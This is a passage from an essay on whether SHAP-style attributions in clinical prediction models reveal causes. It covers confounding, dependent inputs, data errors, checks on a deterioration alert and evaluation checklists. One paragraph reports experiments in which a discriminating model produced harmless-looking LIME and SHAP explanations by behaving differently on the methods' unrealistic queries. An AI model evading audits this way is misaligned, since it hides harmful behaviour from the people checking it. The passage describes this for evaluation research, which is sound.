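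Adjusting for the wrong feature can also bias the estimate. Sales calls increased renewals partly by leading to other contact with the customer, so adjusting for that contact would hide part of the calls' effect. Dillon and colleagues advise that including a feature is generally safer when it is unclear whether it is a confounder or a consequence. That advice is risky in hospital data. In the invented hospital where severity was unrecorded, adding intensive care to the model made asthma look protective, although it was harmful.

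When an important confounder is missing, Dillon and colleagues recommend an experiment or some other source of randomness. A sharp cut-off in who gets a treatment can provide that randomness, as the alert threshold did in the Stanford study.

### Finding out which variables cause the bias

Double machine learning produces one estimate and does not show which confounders made the simple comparison wrong. *ConfoundingSHAP* divides that error among the recorded variables. For each subset of variables, it takes the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients who are alike on that subset, then subtracts the effect estimated with all the variables. The result is the bias from adjusting for that subset alone. The Shapley formula uses these biases to calculate each variable's share of the total.

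In the treatment example, the total bias is 22.5 − (−7.5) = 30 points, and all of it comes from severity. The paper also reports a check of the method on data from a randomised HIV trial. When the researchers changed the data so that some variables influenced both treatment and outcome, the method ranked those variables highest. With the original random assignment, all the values were close to zero, as they should be.

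They then applied it to a well-known study of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to measure pressures. The treatment was catheterisation during the first 24 hours in intensive care, and the outcome was death within 30 days. A score for how severely ill patients were at the start was among the leading confounders. The patient's identification number, which the researchers included as a test, received almost no credit.

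Such a ranking could help a hospital decide which variables to record carefully. But the method measures bias relative to an estimate that uses all the recorded variables, so it treats that estimate as correct. If severity were unrecorded, the total bias would appear to be zero.

### Missing features, dependent inputs and data errors

These methods help most with inputs that depend on one another, and least with errors in the data:

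| Method | Missing causes and treatments | Dependent inputs | Missing or wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric and causal Shapley values | Causal values allow a hidden common cause of two inputs, but not of an input and the outcome | Divide credit using a stated causal order | No correction |
| cc-Shapley values | Assume there are no hidden confounders | Remove false credit that comes from colliders | No correction |
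| Causal SHAP | Assumes there are no hidden variables | Divides credit using a learned graph | No correction, and errors can change the graph |
| Double machine learning | Cannot adjust for an unrecorded confounder | Separates a treatment from recorded confounders | No correction |
| ConfoundingSHAP | Assumes there are no hidden confounders | Shows which recorded variables bias a comparison | No correction |

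Even a moderate number of wrong entries can undo the benefit of a correct graph. Suppose that in the treatment example, staff record the wrong severity for a random 10% of patients. Among patients recorded as severely ill, 39.6% of the treated and 30% of the untreated die. Among those recorded as mildly ill, the figures are 22.5% and 10.5%. Double machine learning would then estimate that the treatment raises mortality by 10.8 percentage points, when it actually lowers it. The bias is this large because half the untreated patients recorded as severely ill are actually mildly ill.

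Noise can also corrupt a learned graph. In the earlier example of low blood pressure, cold hands still helped to predict the outcome after accounting for a noisy pressure reading, so the PC algorithm would keep a link between cold hands and the outcome. Filled-in values can have a similar effect. If a missing test result is estimated from breathing rate, the estimate may look like evidence of a causal link between breathing and the test result.

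### The case for stating the assumptions

Defenders of causal methods can accept all these limits. Their main argument is that a reader who treats an ordinary SHAP list as a list of causes also relies on causal assumptions, but unstated ones. Dillon and colleagues argue that causal claims always require assumptions, and that those needed to interpret an ordinary prediction model causally are often unrealistic. Martin and Haufe add that observational data do not generally reveal the causal structure, so a method that uses only data and a model cannot be expected to remove collider bias.

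Frye and colleagues' method can be used even when nobody knows a patient's full causal graph. A user can specify only what is certain, such as that age comes before blood pressure, and allow the other features in any order. A developer can also calculate the credit under two rival graphs to show how much a disagreement about causes matters. For example, if doctors disagree about whether fever lowers blood pressure or only accompanies low blood pressure, causal Shapley values would give fever 5 points under the first graph and 0 under the second.

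This is a good argument for showing the graph next to the result, so that clinicians can challenge it. The argument is weaker if software learned the graph, since nobody may be able to defend each arrow, and weaker still if the display shows only the corrected bars. A graph of ward B would contain one arrow, from blood pressure to deterioration, and a doctor who saw it could ask why infection was missing.

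## What can an attribution still be used for, and how can it be checked?

Even without a causal graph, an attribution shows which entries moved a model's prediction. Researchers disagree about how much that helps.

One view is that attributions are most valuable to developers, who can use them to find faults. Because a fault is a property of the model, an attribution can reveal it without showing what causes the patient's outcome. Inspection showed that the pneumonia model assigned asthmatics a low risk, and high SHAP values for blood pressure drugs led Grout and colleagues to patients with missing diagnosis codes. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics*, a review of prediction in pregnancy, adds that explanations may help detect data leakage, in which a model receives information it could not have had at the time of the prediction. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for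 Cancer Imaging* criticizes heat maps for often highlighting surgical staples, skin markings and pen marks. But if the model relies on the staples, the heat map is accurate, like the one that highlighted an eyeball in a brain scan.

The main weakness of this view is that people notice only the faults that look wrong to them. Doctors knew that asthma should not protect anyone from pneumonia, but nobody would object to a model that attributes the effect of an unrecorded infection to low blood pressure. Developers can also hide faults. Sarpong and Commey describe experiments in which a model discriminated on real data but produced harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods query the model with unrealistic combinations of inputs, and the model behaved differently on those inputs.

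Developers can plant a fault in a model to test whether an attribution method finds it. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, in which researchers insert a misleading word into the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. A hospital could do the same with a fake ward code. Finding the planted fault would not show that the method can also find one spread thinly over twenty inputs.

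Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, object to explanations of individual predictions, which can reassure a doctor without showing that the prediction is sound. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, describe the same problem for images, where a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction but not what the model detected there. In one example, the heat map for the label "Siberian husky" highlights the dog's snout and paw, and the heat map for the absurd label "transverse flute" looks almost the same.

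Cinà and colleagues reply that hospital records differ from images because every clinician knows what systolic blood pressure is, while a single pixel means nothing. If blood pressure ranks highest, the clinician can judge whether that makes sense, and can discount it if medication explains the value. This answers the objection about heat maps, but in this example the clinician supplies the missing cause from memory. A colleague who doesn't know about the medication would see the same attribution and might draw the wrong conclusion.

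A feature can also measure more than its label suggests. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted live births after fertility treatment, and "embryo quality" had the second-largest SHAP values, just behind the woman's age. But this feature also depends on how many embryos doctors transferred. One embryo scores 1 or 3, depending on whether it is of high quality, and two embryos score 2, 4 or 5. The feature's SHAP values therefore partly reflect a treatment decision. Fu and colleagues warn readers not to read the score as a grade for a single embryo.

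A third position is that attributions can help clinicians decide which entries to look at, but not what to treat. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) cites interviews in which ten clinicians valued feature importance because it drew their attention to specific patient data. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, one participant found SHAP most helpful for the patient's current state and preferred counterfactual explanations for "what-if" questions. A counterfactual explanation lists changes to the inputs that would alter the prediction, so it still describes the model. On ward B, for example, entering a normal blood pressure would lower the predicted risk without helping any patient.

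Matching the explanation to the question is sensible but may be hard to maintain in practice. A nurse who uses the list to decide what to recheck may be deciding on treatment a minute later, with the same list on the screen.

### How clinicians read and act on attributions

Clinicians can learn to read SHAP values. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) report that participants strongly preferred the display with SHAP values and scored almost perfectly when asked to interpret them. A clinician who interprets the values correctly could still mistake the top-ranked feature for the cause of the illness.

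An experiment with 200 lay people in Britain suggests that easy explanations encourage this kind of over-reading. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed participants four types of explanation of a health-risk model and asked whether various statements were true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. This was impossible to infer from the feature importance chart, which showed how much each feature mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. Participants understood that chart better than most of the other explanations, but they were also more likely to infer things it did not show, and those who did were overconfident. The statements were about the model, so even this study did not test beliefs about the causes of disease.

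Several experiments measured what clinicians did:

- **Drug doses.** In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed two drugs for 16 patient cases. An AI suggestion changed their doses significantly, but adding feature importance gave it no more influence. How useful doctors said the explanation was did not correlate with whether it had influenced them.
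- **Brain scans.** *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The last gain was not statistically significant.
- **Gestational age.** In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, predictions reduced clinicians' errors in estimating how far a pregnancy had advanced. Adding explanations did not significantly change their trust or reliance. Their confidence rose, possibly just because they were doing the task for the third time.
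- **Blood products.** *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* tested advice for 63 surgeons and physicians, who made decisions before and after seeing it. A clinical explanation made them accept the advice more often than the result alone or the result with SHAP values.

The last result is useful for design but is also a reason for caution, because greater acceptance helps patients only if the advice is right. An explanation in clinical language may add a causal interpretation that a SHAP plot does not include.

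None of these experiments tested whether clinicians mistake a highly ranked feature for a cause of illness. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a study of how doctors learn when evidence contradicts an AI's suggestions. According to DHInsights, patients in the second experiment recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice that it was useless. Vinas attributes this partly to causal illusion, the belief that two unconnected events are cause and effect. The study shows that doctors can form false causal beliefs while using AI advice, but it did not involve attributions. In experiments with lay people, counterfactual explanations made a model's features seem more like real-world causes.

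Rahman reports that, in interviews about the Queensland deterioration tool, 12 of the 14 doctors and nurses said they would use an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Using an explanation this way is safe. But three wanted the tool to analyse the possible reasons for a patient's decline, and one nurse wanted it to announce a "sepsis trigger". An attribution cannot show why a patient is declining, and a clinician who wants it to may be tempted to read it as a list of causes.

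A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show clinicians an alert like the one on ward B, include the attribution for only half of the clinicians, and ask them all which treatment they would start and why.

### Five checks on one deterioration alert

Suppose a hypothetical model adds up a separate term for each input, predicts an average risk of 8% and raises an alert at 20%. One patient's predicted risk is 26%, with this display:

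| Input | Value | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 3.25 | +5 |
| Systolic pressure | 88 | +4 |
| Mean pressure | 62 | +3 |
| Breathing rate | 26 | +3 |
| Oxygen flow | 4 litres per minute | +2 |
| SpO2 | 94% | +1 |

Each of the following checks starts again from this display.

**Listing the causes and treatments that are not in the data** can expose missing features. For this patient, the list might include infection, bleeding and an epidural (pain relief that can lower blood pressure). A rough calculation then shows whether an item could matter. If infection raises the risk by 35 points, and is 20 percentage points more common at pressures this low than on the ward as a whole, it could account for 35 × 0.2 = 7 points, which is all the credit the two pressures receive. The list cannot show whether this patient has an infection, and it leaves out any cause nobody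 thought of.

**Refitting the model on resamples and comparing the rankings** can expose inputs that depend on one another. Over 100 refits, systolic and mean blood pressure might each receive anywhere from 0 to 7 points of credit, while their total stays close to 7. The display should then not rank one above the other. But a stable ranking does not show that an input is a cause. If nobody recorded infection, it is missing from every resample, and every refit will assign its credit to blood pressure.

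**Comparing grouped with single vital signs** also exposes dependent inputs and needs no refitting. The two pressures together contribute +7, breathing and oxygen together +6, and lactate +5, so lactate falls from first place to last. This order depends on who chose the groups. A doctor who regards lactate as another sign of poor circulation could group it with the pressures, for a total of +12. Grouping also cannot show whether raising the blood pressure would help.

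**Masking values and restoring them** can show when an attribution gives credit to a missing value. Suppose nobody has measured this patient's lactate, and the 3.25 is an estimate. With an average lactate of 2, the predicted risk is 21%, so the alert remains. But each unit of lactate adds 4 points, so a real result of 1 would lower the risk to 17% and cancel the alert. Developers can estimate how often this would happen by hiding the results of past patients who had the test and then restoring them, as Kamalov did with the dementia tests. The estimate may not hold for patients who never had the test, because doctors choose whom to test.

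Masking can also mislead when inputs are related. Replacing a patient's mean pressure with the average while leaving systolic pressure at 88 describes a patient who could not exist. Sarpong and Commey describe deleting the feature and training a new model instead, which takes more computation. However, if developers delete systolic pressure, the new model can use mean pressure instead and lose almost no accuracy, even if the original model relied on systolic pressure.

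**Tracing the leading values to the raw record** can expose wrong, late and contradictory entries. For example, the record might show that a nurse used a cuff that was too large, which gives falsely low readings, and that a repeat with the right size was normal. Using the repeat reading would remove both pressure contributions and lower the risk to 19%, below the alert threshold. Tracing cannot reveal an oximeter that reads too high in patients with darker skin, because the raw record contains the same wrong number. Correcting one patient's entry also leaves similar errors in the training data.

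Staff can list missing causes and trace values at the bedside, although a busy ward may have time to trace only one or two. The other three checks are for developers to do before the alert goes live.

Some recent studies run related checks on whole datasets. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, predicted calcium deposits in the heart's arteries from routine check-ups. They compared the 683 people they had excluded for incomplete data with those they had kept. Of the excluded people, 7.03% had deposits, compared with 4.61% of the others, so the model had learned from a somewhat healthier group. The comparison does not show how the SHAP ranking would have changed with everyone included.

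Fu and colleagues tested their fertility model on later patients, and its AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.712. They also varied the number of inputs and how they handled missing values. These are useful tests of the model's predictions, but an explanation needs separate tests because the ranking of inputs can change while accuracy stays about the same.

### What two recent checklists ask for

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, set out 14 items for evaluating explanations. They drew on interviews with clinicians and on earlier research, and they call the checklist provisional. The items fall into four categories:

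- **Purpose:** what the explanation is for.
- **Clinical attributes:** whether it is relevant, fits medical knowledge and supports action. Clinicians rate each on a four-point scale.
- **Decision attributes:** correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness and causal validity.
- **Model attributes:** links to the patient's history, fairness, troubleshooting, interpretation and limitations.

According to the causal validity item, SHAP and LIME show correlations and cannot reliably guide decisions in intensive care, where vital signs are closely related. Its advice to compare explanations with a causal baseline is good, but hospitals seldom have such a baseline, because it would require knowing the true effects in advance.

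Brankovic and colleagues advise showing clinicians only highly relevant variables that they can act on, and leaving out or playing down others such as length of stay. This could make the display less accurate. In the group's earlier work, an administrative feature ranked first in more than a third of the XGBoost explanations. Hiding it would make the list look more clinical but remove the input the model had relied on most. A bar labelled "other inputs", showing their total attribution, would avoid this.

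Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items and applies to any study that uses additive attributions. Researchers report which output they explained, how they defined and grouped the features, the reference they compared with, and the rule for left-out features. They also report technical details, such as random seeds, and the results of tests. One test replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If the attribution doesn't change, it was not describing the model. The final item covers known weaknesses, such as the correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio in their example, a credit-risk model.

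Both checklists cover dependent inputs much better than the other two problems:

| Problem | CLIX-M | Sarpong and Commey |
|---|---|---|
| Missing causes and treatments | No specific item, though authors must discuss causal validity | No specific item, though causal misreading is among the listed weaknesses |
| Dependent inputs | Resampling, retraining and a note on related vital signs | Grouping, the rule for left-out features and a warning about correlation |
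| Missing or wrong values | A general reminder about data quality | No specific item |

A developer could complete all ten of Sarpong and Commey's items for ward B without mentioning infection. It would help if authors also listed the important causes and treatments that the model does not receive, and if displays marked each value as measured or estimated, with the time of measurement.

### Why a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a cause

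Many recent clinical papers state clearly that attributions do not establish causes. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* says that its SHAP values describe the model and do not establish that any feature causes sepsis. *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, a study of liver abscesses, distinguishes association from causal plausibility and names inputs that overlap, such as diabetes and age. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that five clinicians found its SHAP rankings consistent with their experience, but still calls the rankings hypothesis-generating.

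In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues (2026) used data from the emergency departments of 11 Spanish hospitals to predict whether patients had low or high blood glucose, with an accuracy of 70% to 74%. Among patients younger than 87, high glucose was more common in those with a temperature above 36 °C, a creatinine above 1.5 mg/dL and a platelet count below 200,000. They write that their approach "offers insights into glycemic variability mechanisms".

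A doctor could explain the creatinine result in at least two ways. Diabetes often damages the kidneys, but very high glucose also makes people lose water, and dehydration raises creatinine, so the high glucose may have come first. Low glucose can also lower body temperature. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. Rotbei and colleagues also replaced missing values with −1, so a patient with no platelet count could end up in the group "below 200,000". Fewer than 5% of the values for each variable were missing, so this probably had a small effect, but someone reading the rule would not know that missing values had been replaced.

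Plausibility is weak evidence that a feature is a cause, because features often look plausible whether or not they are causes. Suppose 30% of top-ranked features are causes, and a doctor finds 95% of the causes and 80% of the non-causes plausible. A plausible feature then has a 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.56) = 34% chance of being a cause, only four percentage points above the original 30%. If the doctor found only 10% of the non-causes plausible, the chance would be 80%.

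The first case is more realistic in medicine because developers usually choose inputs that doctors already consider relevant. Li and colleagues selected candidate inputs for their documented roles in artery disease, so almost any ranking would have looked reasonable. Pulse rate came fourth, although the median pulse was 79 in people with calcium deposits and 80 in people without. Pulse may help the model interpret another input, as oxygen flow helps with saturation, or its rank may be due to chance. Few readers would question its rank, because a link between pulse and heart disease sounds natural.

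An explanation can be designed to look plausible. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, fitted explanations to the outputs of an insulin-dosing model, with a penalty for breaking rules based on medical guidelines. Three experts reviewed the results, and the team adjusted the rules until the explanations matched medical common sense, so it was expected that the explanations would then agree well with expert opinion. The penalty changed only the explanations, so it could have hidden a strange input that the model relied on. Junior doctors chose insulin doses more accurately with the system, with little change among senior doctors. An explanation may therefore help its readers even if it doesn't describe the model accurately.

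Agreement between explanation methods doesn't show that a feature is a cause. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends backing up SHAP with methods such as LIME to confirm robustness. Its example is a model for intensive care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which sedative use was among the leading predictors. Even if every method ranked sedative use highly, it could still be only a sign of how ill the patients were.

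Implausible explanations can be more informative than plausible ones. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* calls it "reassuring" that its attributions match what cardiologists know, and the match does make some gross faults less likely. A clear mismatch, like the asthma result, gives developers something specific to investigate. It may reflect a data error, the effect of a treatment or, occasionally, a real discovery, so they should look at the records before deleting the feature.
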